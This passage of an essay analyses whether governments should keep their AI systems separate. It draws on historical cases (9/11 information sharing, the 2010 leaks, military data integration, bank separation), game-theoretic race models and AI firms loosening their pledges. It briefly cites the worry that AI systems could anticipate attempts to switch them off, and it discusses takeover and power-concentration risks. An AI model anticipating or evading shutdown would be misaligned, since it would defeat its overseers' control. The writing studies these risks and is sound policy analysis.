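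The misreadings lasted because people had more to fear from sharing information than from withholding it. The Justice Department office that took FISA requests to the court threatened to stop doing so unless it controlled what prosecutors received. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could end their careers. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that information was not flowing as intended, but the problem persisted.

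If Jane and Dave had shared what they knew on 11 June, the investigators would have had 92 days before the attacks. Instead, the FBI had 21 days from the discovery on 21 August, and it took a week to send the request. The 9/11 Commission believes that a better-staffed search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, and that arresting them could have disrupted the plot. It adds that the investigators would have needed luck as well as skill. The failure to share may therefore have had enormous consequences, but nobody can say how likely a different outcome was.

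### The leaks of 2010

After the September 11 attacks, Congress relaxed the FISA rules and agencies let more of one another's staff see their files. The State Department, for example, put many of its diplomatic cables on a secret military network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables, many of them unrelated to Iraq, and several hundred thousand military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them. The State Department then reversed some of the sharing by cutting the military network off from its cable database.

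A simple formula shows why wide access is dangerous. If n people can read a database and each has an independent chance q of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that q, the chance that any one reader leaks in a given year, is one in a million. The chance of a leak is then about 0.5 per cent a year with 5,000 readers and about 39 per cent with 500,000.

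However, the investigators at the New York meeting needed only a few facts about one man, whereas Manning could read a whole collection. A limit on how many records one analyst could copy might have prevented most of the leak and would not have stopped anyone from asking about Mihdhar. A government can therefore reduce both dangers by making it easy to get an answer to a specific question and hard to copy a whole database.

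The formula does not apply to AI agents that are copies of one model, because the copies are not independent. An agent can also read and copy files much faster than an analyst, and recent orders to merge US government data increase the amount of data one agent could reach.

### Connecting the American armed services

The US armed services bought most of their command systems separately. In an example from Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025), the operators of an Army radar that detects incoming missiles may need several minutes to radio a warning to a Navy ship or an Air Force interceptor. The Department of Defense wants to connect such systems under a plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which also covers space, cyberspace and allied forces. *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) reports that one motive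 is competition with China, which is pursuing its own version or a countermeasure.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. Its report *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes the usual alternative to connected systems as "swivel chair" analysis, in which staff read several screens and type the data into another system. The Department of Defense requested more than $1.4 billion in the 2025 fiscal year for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), its effort to connect these systems. Officials first promised to connect every sensor to every weapon, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this as unrealistic. A document from October 2024 instead lists 12 functions, such as tracking targets and sharing data with allies.

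GAO found that the services and regional commands were still running largely separate projects, and that the department had no good way to guide their spending or measure progress. Many of the obstacles were institutional:

- Officials classify data too strictly and find it hard to change the label later.
- Intelligence agencies and the military use different data standards.
- Each service tends to put its own programmes ahead of joint ones.
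- Contractors own some of the interfaces through which programs exchange data.
- If Australia and Japan have no agreement to share data with each other, the United States cannot put both on one network, even if it has agreements with each of them.

GAO made three recommendations, and its website still listed all of them as open in July 2026.

The Army's part of the work has similar problems. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) calls for better schedule and cost information on its new battlefield network. The Army plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 but has no estimate of the network's lifetime cost, according to the trade site Executive Gov. The policy site Legis1 reports that budget documents so far include about $3.3 billion for the network. A state that keeps its systems separate for decades may face a large bill when it needs to connect them. Still, Williams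 (2026) reports in *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* that recent exercises brought the Army and its foreign partners closer to seeing their data on a single screen.

Connecting systems has already saved time in some cases. Planners at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used to collect information from operations and logistics staff separately and combine it in documents and slides. After the Defense Department joined two data systems, planners could see at once whether a proposed operation would run short of supplies. Central Command also told GAO that new ways of sharing and processing data let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and much of the gain may come from the processing rather than the sharing.

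The best-known measurements of decision time come from Air Force experiments with AI planning tools. Henley (2025) reports that in the second experiment, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says that the software was about as accurate as people. The third experiment covered plans that involved several services. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were usable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were usable.

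Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not usually cover such a scenario, so the people were at a disadvantage. More importantly, the experiment compared software with people, not one merged system with several separate ones, so the 18 minutes saved are a benefit of automation. Separate AI systems might save almost as much.

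Legal authority also remains divided when data is shared. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that the officers who manage air battles cannot order space or cyber operations themselves. If getting approval for one takes ten minutes, reducing planning time from 19 minutes to one reduces the total from 29 minutes to 11. Planning becomes 19 times faster, but the whole process becomes only 2.6 times faster.

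Military commanders have a special reason to keep systems that can work alone, because an enemy will try to cut the links between them. Networks that share data quickly are targets for cyberattack, and radio links that work in training may fail under jamming, as Military Embedded Systems points out. *Connected to Win* (Henley, 2026) describes an exercise in which junior commanders practised making decisions without reliable communications. A planning system that needs constant access to a central model would not work in those conditions.

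US Defense Department officials told the Government Accountability Office that they want to connect data that stays in different systems, and that there will be no single data repository. But some officials worried that the department's experiments relied on one contractor's AI software, and that changing supplier would become expensive. The military services could keep separate databases and commanders and still all depend on the same software.

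### Separating banks by law

The US Congress separated commercial banks from investment banks in the Banking Act of 1933, often called the Glass–Steagall Act. Commercial banks take deposits and make loans, while investment banks help companies sell shares and bonds, which is called *underwriting*. J.P. Morgan chose to remain a commercial bank, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

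Congress feared, among other things, that banks would sell bad securities to their own customers. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) found little sign of this in the 1920s. Securities that commercial banks underwrote through affiliates defaulted less often than similar ones from independent investment banks. The study does not settle whether losses on securities could have brought down a bank that held people's savings.

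The separation weakened long before Congress repealed it. The law barred a commercial bank from owning a firm "engaged principally" in securities. In 1987 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, decided that a bank's subsidiary could earn up to 5 per cent of its revenue from underwriting that the bank itself could not do. It raised the limit to 10 per cent in 1989 and 25 per cent in 1996. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned an investment bank, under a temporary exemption. Congress removed the ban on such combinations the following year.

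Competition drove much of this. At home, large companies were borrowing from investors instead of banks, and savers were moving money from deposits into funds that paid more interest. Abroad, American banks faced European rivals that could offer both loans and underwriting. A 1978 law had also let some foreign banks keep the securities businesses they already owned in the United States. Domestic competition was probably the stronger pressure, because the foreign subsidiaries of American banks could already underwrite in markets such as London. The separation lasted more than half a century, but it depended on a vague phrase that regulators could reinterpret under pressure.

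### How much do banks save by combining?

Studies of bank costs disagree about whether combined banks are cheaper to run, although they should show a large saving if there were one. They disagree partly because there are few specialised banks, as Pulley and Humphrey noted, and partly because they measure different things.

In *Do consumers pay for one-stop banking?*, Berger, Humphrey and Pulley (1996) looked for extra revenue at American banks that supplied deposits and loans together, and found essentially none. In *Cost and profit efficiency of financial conglomerates and universal banks in Europe*, Vander Vennet (2002) found that European banks with a wide range of businesses were often more efficient than specialised ones.

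Other studies measure prices or market value. Drucker and Puri (2005), in *On the Benefits of Concurrent Lending and Underwriting*, found that companies paid less when one bank both lent to them and underwrote their shares, as one would expect if a bank can use the same information for both. But Laeven and Levine (2007), in *Is there a diversification discount in financial conglomerates?*, found that investors valued diversified financial firms at less than the sum of comparable specialised ones. A bank may therefore save money by sharing information but lose more because managers cannot control such a complicated firm. Weak banks may also be more likely to diversify, in which case there would be a discount even if combining activities did no harm.

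Government support complicates all of these estimates. If lenders expect a state to rescue a very large bank, they charge it less interest. The bank's lower costs then look like an economy of scope, although taxpayers bear the risk.

### Coordination in 2008 and Britain's ring-fence

The 2008 financial crisis is mixed evidence for separating commercial from investment banking. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks without large deposit businesses, and both failed. Citigroup, formed by a 1998 merger, combined almost every kind of financial business and needed a large government rescue. Combined firms also helped in the emergency when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 would have prevented both purchases.

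The division between authorities caused more obvious trouble. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervised Bear Stearns, but only the Federal Reserve could lend it money. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve had to decide within a few days whether to rescue a firm it did not supervise. The two authorities did not sign a general agreement to share information until July, almost four months later.

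In September, Barclays, a British bank, tried to buy Lehman over a weekend. The deal needed a guarantee of Lehman's trades, and the British regulator would not waive a rule requiring Barclays to get its shareholders' approval first. American officials complained that they had learned of the problem too late, while British officials said they had raised their concerns earlier. Either way, the two governments were still discussing basic legal conditions hours before Lehman went bankrupt. They could have settled such questions in advance without merging their regulators.

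Britain later chose a partial separation known as *ring-fencing*. Since 2019, its largest banks have had to put ordinary deposits and payments into a subsidiary with its own capital and board. The rest of the group may still do investment banking, but it must deal with the ring-fenced bank as it would with an unrelated company. The two can share computer systems and support staff if these would keep working when part of the group failed.

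The Independent Commission on Banking, which proposed the scheme in 2011, estimated that its reforms would cost British banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year. Many of those costs would be transfers within the economy, so the commission put the loss of national output at £1 billion to £3 billion a year. It estimated that financial crises cost an average of around £40 billion a year, so the reforms would pay for themselves if they reduced that cost by 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. The estimates also cover higher capital requirements, so ring-fencing alone should cost less. Nobody has measured its benefit, because no major British bank has failed since 2019.

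The government has since relaxed the scheme. In February 2025 it raised the deposit threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion and exempted banks that do little trading. That spring the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked for ring-fencing to end, while Barclays supported keeping it. In July 2025 the government announced a further review. As in the United States, pressure to loosen the separation grew as the crisis receded.

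Britain has also relaxed its ring-fencing rules in an emergency. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States in March 2023, its British subsidiary needed a buyer within days. The Treasury changed the rules over a weekend so that HSBC's ring-fenced bank could buy the subsidiary for £1 and lend it money. The exception covered only that purchase, and the rules otherwise stayed in force.

### Bank runs at the speed of AI

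Banking crises are getting faster. Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $16.7 billion in about ten days in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, mostly with phones and computers. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will speed up crises further. Danielsson (2024) uses a game-theoretic model in which AI worsens existing weaknesses such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of cash. AI systems process information quickly, learn from similar data, and have more reason to sell or withdraw when others do.

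A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that a bank loses w if it pulls its money out of a market early, and a larger amount L if it stays while others leave. It loses nothing if everyone stays. If p is the chance that others will leave, the bank should pull out when

p > w / L

With w at 1 and L at 10, a 10 per cent chance is enough to make a bank leave. Banks whose staff read the news at different speeds will reach that threshold at different times, which gives the authorities time to act. AI systems with the same data may all reach it within seconds. If the central bank promises emergency loans that reduce L to 2, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and the banks may stay. But the promise only works if the banks' systems receive news of it before they act.

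Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) therefore recommend that financial authorities build expertise in AI, link their own AI systems directly to those of the banks, and set up *triggered facilities*, which start emergency measures automatically when agreed conditions are met. An authority could use its linked system to test how a bank's system would respond if prices fell by a tenth. The bank would not have to hand over its customers' records or give up control of its system.

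Markets already use simple automatic trading pauses. On 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell suddenly, an exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that a similar switch would work for AI. Once banks depend on AI to function, turning it off might do more damage than leaving it on, and the systems may anticipate the shutdown.

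The links themselves also have problems. Crises are rare and each one is different, so an authority's AI will have few examples to learn from, as Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) acknowledge. A bank's AI might learn exactly what triggers an emergency loan and take more risk as a result. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most banks and authorities to run the same few models. If so, an authority's system may share the mistakes of the bank systems it queries.

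Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is theoretical and no crisis has yet tested it, but it is a serious argument against AI systems that can communicate only through human officials. World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* adds that the authorities cannot slow banks' adoption of AI, because a bank that adopts it gains an advantage that its competitors must match. If so, supervisors will need fast links whether or not they approve.

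### Emergency links between separate AI systems

Some causes of delay in these cases would matter less with AI. Software can check a sharing rule in seconds, and could have told Jane which office to ask for permission. Copies of one model also have no careers to protect. However, a developer could accidentally reproduce the FBI's excessive caution by training a model with a heavy penalty for revealing a secret and only a slight one for withholding a warning. A government should test its systems for both mistakes.

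Other causes would remain, because separate operators would still compete for money, classify data differently and answer to different laws. Estimates of economies of scope in banking are also hard to apply to AI, because they depend on branches, customers and expected government rescues.

The cases also offer little evidence about separate AI models, because all of these institutions had different staff who could notice one another's mistakes, whereas copies of one model often could not. British ring-fencing has a similar weakness if a ring-fenced bank and the rest of its group share faulty software.

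Common data standards would make it cheaper to keep systems separate. If every agency records names, places and accounts in the same format, one agency can check whether another has information about a person without seeing its files. In June 2001, even a reply confirming that information existed and naming an official to ask would have told the investigators where to look. Standards are much easier to agree on before agencies buy their systems than afterwards, as the Army's network suggests.

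A state can also agree on emergency links in advance. An agreement between bank supervisors and military planners, for instance, could specify:

- which events open the link, and which officials in each organisation must confirm them
- which questions each system may ask, and how many records it may receive
- when the link closes again, and who reviews what passed through it.

Someone would have to maintain and test such a link, and an attacker could fake an emergency to open it. Requiring two organisations to confirm the emergency reduces that risk but takes time, so each system should be able to carry out alone any response that must happen within seconds. Regular exercises would show whether officials understand the rules. The FBI learned too late that its officials did not. Some exercises should take place with the link cut, because an enemy may cut it in a real crisis.

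## Models and experiments on racing under competition

Competition helped to weaken the legal separation of American banks. No law enforces voluntary separation of AI systems, so it could end sooner if firms or states that merge their systems take customers or influence from those that do not. A simple model shows when that would happen.

### Two rivals and one market

Suppose two rivals share a market worth 100, and each has 50 while both keep their AI systems separate. The 100 could be yearly profit for firms, or influence or security for states. If only one rival integrates, meaning it merges its systems across functions, its lower costs and faster decisions let it take an amount g from the other. Each integration also causes an expected harm h to both rivals, because a fault in a merged system can spread to markets and networks they both depend on.

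If only one side integrates, it ends with 50 + g − h and its rival ends with 50 − g − h. If both integrate, neither takes anything from the other, but each suffers two harms and ends with 50 − 2h.

If the other side stays separate, integrating pays when 50 + g − h is more than 50. If the other side has already integrated, it pays when 50 − 2h is more than 50 − g − h. Both conditions reduce to

g > h

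Each rival therefore integrates whenever g exceeds h, whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up below the 50 they started with.

If g is 10 and h is 6, a lone integrator has 54 and its rival 34. Each side does better by integrating, whether its rival stays separate (54 rather than 50) or integrates (38 rather than 34), so both integrate and end with 38 each. Economists call this kind of game a *prisoner's dilemma*. The integrator's gain of 10 is its rival's loss, so the pair gains nothing from it, and the integrator ignores the harm of 6 that it causes the other side.

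The size of g depends on the economies of scope from merging. If separate deployments of one model keep most of the savings on training, and the functions rarely depend on each other, merging will attract few customers and g will be small.

### When separation survives

Suppose a court or regulator makes each integrator pay 8. If the other side is separate, integrating now brings 46 and staying separate brings 50. If the other side has integrated, the figures are 30 and 34. Both therefore stay separate, as they would with any expected payment above g − h, which is 4 here. If the authorities detect only 40 per cent of integrations, the expected payment falls to 3.2 and both rivals integrate again. The integrator could instead be made to compensate its rival, but only for the harm of 6, because a firm cannot normally sue for customers it lost to a cheaper product. That would be enough here,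 but not if g were 15, because g − h would then be 9.

A smaller advantage, g, would also keep systems separate, even without a penalty. When g is 5, a lone integrator gets 49, less than the 50 it would get by staying separate. Common data standards and emergency links agreed in advance would lower g by giving separate systems some of the speed of a merged one.

Integration may also enlarge the market, for example by making new services possible. The table includes two cases in which each integration adds value that the rivals share equally.

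| Case | Lone integrator | Its rival | Both integrate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 10, h = 6 | 54 | 34 | 38 | both integrate and lose |
| The same, with liability of 8 | 46 | 34 | 30 | both stay separate |
| g = 5, h = 6 | 49 | 39 | 38 | both stay separate |
| g = 5, each integration adds 4 | 51 | 41 | 42 | both integrate and lose |
| g = 10, each integration adds 16 | 62 | 42 | 54 | both integrate and gain |

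A little growth can thus undo a stable separation and leave both rivals worse off. When each integration adds more than 12 (2h), both rivals do better with merged systems than with separate ones. The public might still object if much of the harm fell on people outside the market.

The result also depends on who bears the harm. In the basic case, each integration does 12 units of harm in total, 6 to each side. If the integrator bore 11 of the 12, the harm to it would exceed the 10 it gained from merging, and it would choose to stay separate. Governments may often be in this position, because a coup or a failure that stops benefit payments hurts mainly the state that merged its systems. However, the person who decides may not count those harms, and a leader who wants more power may see control over every system as a benefit.

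### Repeated games and hidden breaches

Firms and states usually compete for years, so a promise to stay separate can be worth keeping. Suppose that each rival stays separate as long as the other does, and integrates for good once it sees a breach. A rival that breaks the promise gets 54 instead of 50 in one round, then 38 instead of 50 in every later round. Let δ be the value it places on the next round relative to the present one. It keeps the promise when

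δ ≥ (g − h) / (g + h)

With g at 10 and h at 6, the threshold is 0.25. Most firms value next year's profit at far more than a quarter of this year's, so separation looks fairly safe if the other side can see a breach at once.

If a breach stays hidden for k rounds, δᵏ must reach the same threshold. A firm that values each year half as much as the one before keeps its promise if a breach would be discovered after one year, but breaks it if it can hide the breach for three.

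Some kinds of separation are easier to observe than others. A rival can usually find out whether two systems have different operators, but it would struggle to learn whether two supposedly sealed deployments share a memory or whether two models were built from the same base model.

Even when rivals can see an act, they may not be able to tell whether it breaches an agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that firms may be unable to tell whether a competitor is keeping an agreement on responsible development. If a bank supervisor's system answers three urgent questions from the army, a rival state could see a permitted emergency exchange or the start of a merger. Some forgiveness helps, because otherwise one misunderstanding could end the agreement permanently. Askell and colleagues also point out that very rapid progress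 could make AI development more like a game played only once. A developer that expects to leave its rivals far behind has little reason to fear how they will respond later.

### Trust and shared gains

Askell and colleagues study the incentives of AI companies in a more general game. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety. Let p be the chance it gives to the other company cooperating. It should cooperate when

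p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects, and d if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive when trust is higher, when mutual cooperation brings more, when a company loses less by cooperating alone, when cheating brings less, or when mutual cheating is worse.

Trust alone doesn't change the best choice in the basic two-player case, because integrating is better by 4 whether or not the rival stays separate. Trust matters if separation brings a shared reward. Suppose that customers pay more for AI from an industry with a good safety record, and that this is worth 6 to each rival when both stay separate. Each then has 56, more than the 54 from integrating alone, but a rival that expects the other to integrate should still integrate too. With these numbers, a rival should stay separate only if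 it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

Rivals may also disagree about the danger. If g is 10, a firm that estimates h at 12 stays separate, while a rival that estimates it at 6 integrates and takes the first firm's customers. Better evidence on the risks could bring their estimates closer together, and might also show that the advantage is smaller than they think. Being first is not always an advantage, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, because later companies can use the leader's research and learn more about the market before they invest.

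### Races between many teams

In the two-player model, each side makes one yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models any number of teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and choose how much risk to take. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

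A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures *enmity*. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a disaster is now more likely if it does, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

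s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

The next table uses the model's formulas with enmity set to 1. Dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest when µ is 1, but only a tenth as much when µ is 10.

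| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

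Information increases the danger because teams can see when cutting safety would change the result. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. A leader who knows it is far ahead can be careful, but in this model that benefit never outweighs the added danger from close races.

Both results complicate the case for separation. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, whereas Forethought wants governments to buy from several independent suppliers. Armstrong and colleagues' model treats any safe AI as a success for its builder and omits the possibility that the winner seizes power, which is the main danger that having several suppliers guards against. A state could reduce the conflict between the two recommendations by buying from several suppliers without rewarding the fastest one.

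The finding on information concerns how capable rivals' systems are, so it is compatible with the repeated game, in which rivals need to see breaches. Inspectors could confirm that a rival's systems are separate without reporting how capable they are. This would be difficult in practice, because inspectors who check the connections between systems may learn a lot about what the systems do.

The model is also very stylised, with one race, one winner, and teams that all reason their way to the same equilibrium. Merging government systems is only one possible way to gain speed by giving up some safety, and nobody has measured µ or e for it.

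### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company that competed with one other. In every round both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

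| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

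The prize gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both chose Safe for nine rounds, each would get 59 points. Even in the most dangerous group, a player who switched to Unsafe in one of those rounds would win the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 7 points in that group. In the safest group each could expect 61, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, so those players faced no dilemma.

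The results supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60 per cent, and a separate test of their risk attitudes did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group but reported its results inconsistently. They write in one passage that this group chose Unsafe less often than the others, but their regressions indicate the opposite.

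They then looked for other patterns and found that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. In their fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when they left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

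The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had done so. The preregistered type of analysis gave weaker results, and neither the opponent's move nor the player's position quite reached significance.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations of players with four fixed strategies. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, while at 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. This agrees with the repeated game, in which players keep a promise longer when they would lose more by breaking it. But the simulation matched the real players best when the simulated players behaved very randomly, so it explains only part of what people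 did.

The experiment is weak evidence of how firms and states would treat separated AI systems. Individuals played a short game for small stakes, while companies have boards and lawyers, and governments have rival ministries and legislatures. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a failed AI system may hurt everyone. Still, many people took large risks knowing that they would bear the harm themselves. A state that would bear most of the harm from merging its systems might do the same if it feared falling behind.

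### Does rivalry force adoption?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, think that competition could push firms and states to deploy unsafe AI even when this is in nobody's interest. Militaries might adopt autonomous weapons and automated cyberwarfare, in which an accident could escalate before people can intervene. Companies might replace workers, put profit before safety and come to depend on their AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Public control through a single government project would create the single controller that advocates of separation fear.

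Many specialists share the concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity. The experts' average estimate was a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations took no further measures against AI risks. With practical measures in place, the estimate fell below 10 per cent, while the one for extreme centralisation of power stayed above 10 per cent. "Catastrophic" covered a loss of $100 billion as well as a million deaths. These figures are expert opinions and do not measure the effects of competition.

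Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that states can avoid a race and would benefit from doing so. They start with the view they oppose, that whoever builds AGI first will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world. They then change a state's payoffs in three steps. The payoffs rank outcomes by the state's preference but don't measure how strongly it prefers one to another.

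| Assumption | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects dangers such as loss of control over AI, war to stop a rival from getting ahead, and greater nuclear instability. The second reflects doubts about the value of winning, since a small lead may not be enough for dominance and the losing side could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The last change adds the benefits of lower military tension and cooperation on safety.

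The argument depends heavily on the last step. In the first three rows, a state that races never does worse than one that holds back. That would change if a mutual race were worse for a state than letting its rival win, as it might be if the race risked human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their numbers. In the last row, holding back is best if the other state does the same, but racing is still best if the other state races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely states are to cooperate in this way, and take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

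They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that one state's decision affects the other's. If the United States races, China has more reason to do so, and predicting that a race is inevitable can help cause one. They also argue that no race to AGI had begun when they wrote in July 2025, citing low government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers moving between countries, and open-weight models. Those conditions can change quickly, so this argument may already be out of date.

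Their case should apply more easily to merging existing systems than to building AGI. Linking a benefits office to an army is unlikely to let a state dominate the world, so a government that holds back risks much less. Holding back is riskier in fast military or cyber defence, where even a short delay could decide the outcome.

### Laws for firms and verification for states

A law can apply the same rule to every firm in a market, so no firm loses customers by obeying it. Askell and colleagues think this helps explain why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and pressure from customers make them pay for more of the damage their unsafe products cause.

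Industries can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects American nuclear plants and has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a safety programme in the chemical industry. A likely reason is the institute's agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the institute's programme and impose penalties. AI firms that agreed to keep their systems separate would probably need similar government backing, and their agreement would have to comply with antitrust law.

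Law has limits too. AI companies can move to another country, and a regulator may not understand a system well enough to judge its risks. Liability is also weak against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

No regulator can impose the same rule on all states. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, states need verification, which shows whether each side is keeping an agreement, and enforcement, which penalizes any side that breaks it. Economic sanctions are one possible penalty, but few concrete proposals are strong enough to restrain a major power.

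Separation would be especially hard to verify. Training the most advanced models may continue to require large computing centres, which other states can monitor fairly easily. But connecting two existing government systems may need only a cable and new permissions, and an inspector would have to enter secret networks to find the connection. Some writers propose threatening sabotage to deter states from building superintelligent AI. Using such threats to prevent mergers would have the same problem, since a state cannot respond to a merger it has not noticed.

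A treaty is therefore a weak basis for keeping systems separate inside governments. The better hope is that each state keeps its systems apart to protect itself, as in the version of the two-player model where most of the harm falls on the player that integrates. A legislature that controls the budget or a court that can block data transfers can make a leader take that harm seriously, even when foreign rivals have merged their systems.

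## What AI firms and governments did with limits under pressure

Firms and governments have already had to choose between keeping a limit on AI and keeping up with a rival. Most of those limits cover how customers may use a model or how fast a developer may build the next one, so they show only by analogy whether a commitment to keep military, financial and administrative systems separate would hold. In their best-known pledges, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not promise separate models, or even separate copies of one model, for each kind of work.

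The analogy probably makes separation look harder to keep than it is. A firm that refuses weapons work loses that customer entirely, perhaps to a rival, while a firm that runs sealed copies of its model for an army and a bank can serve both and pays only the extra cost of sealing them. However, outsiders can see a new weapons contract more easily than a hidden link between sealed copies, so a firm could abandon separation with much less embarrassment than it could abandon a ban on weapons work.

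### Three pledges that firms loosened

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then replaced the ban with a general rule against using its services to harm people, which still barred developing weapons. It said some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the US military's research agency. In December 2024 it began working with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones, and the following June the US Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI did not say that competitors had forced the change, and the prospect of new customers may be enough to explain it.

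Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. The promise followed protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google deleted both commitments in February 2025, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some military work. Two Google executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. This is the clearest case of a firm citing a race, although the race it described was between countries.

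In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it revised the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. This reasoning resembles the two-player race model, in which neither side gains by holding back alone. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception removes most of the original promise.

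### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

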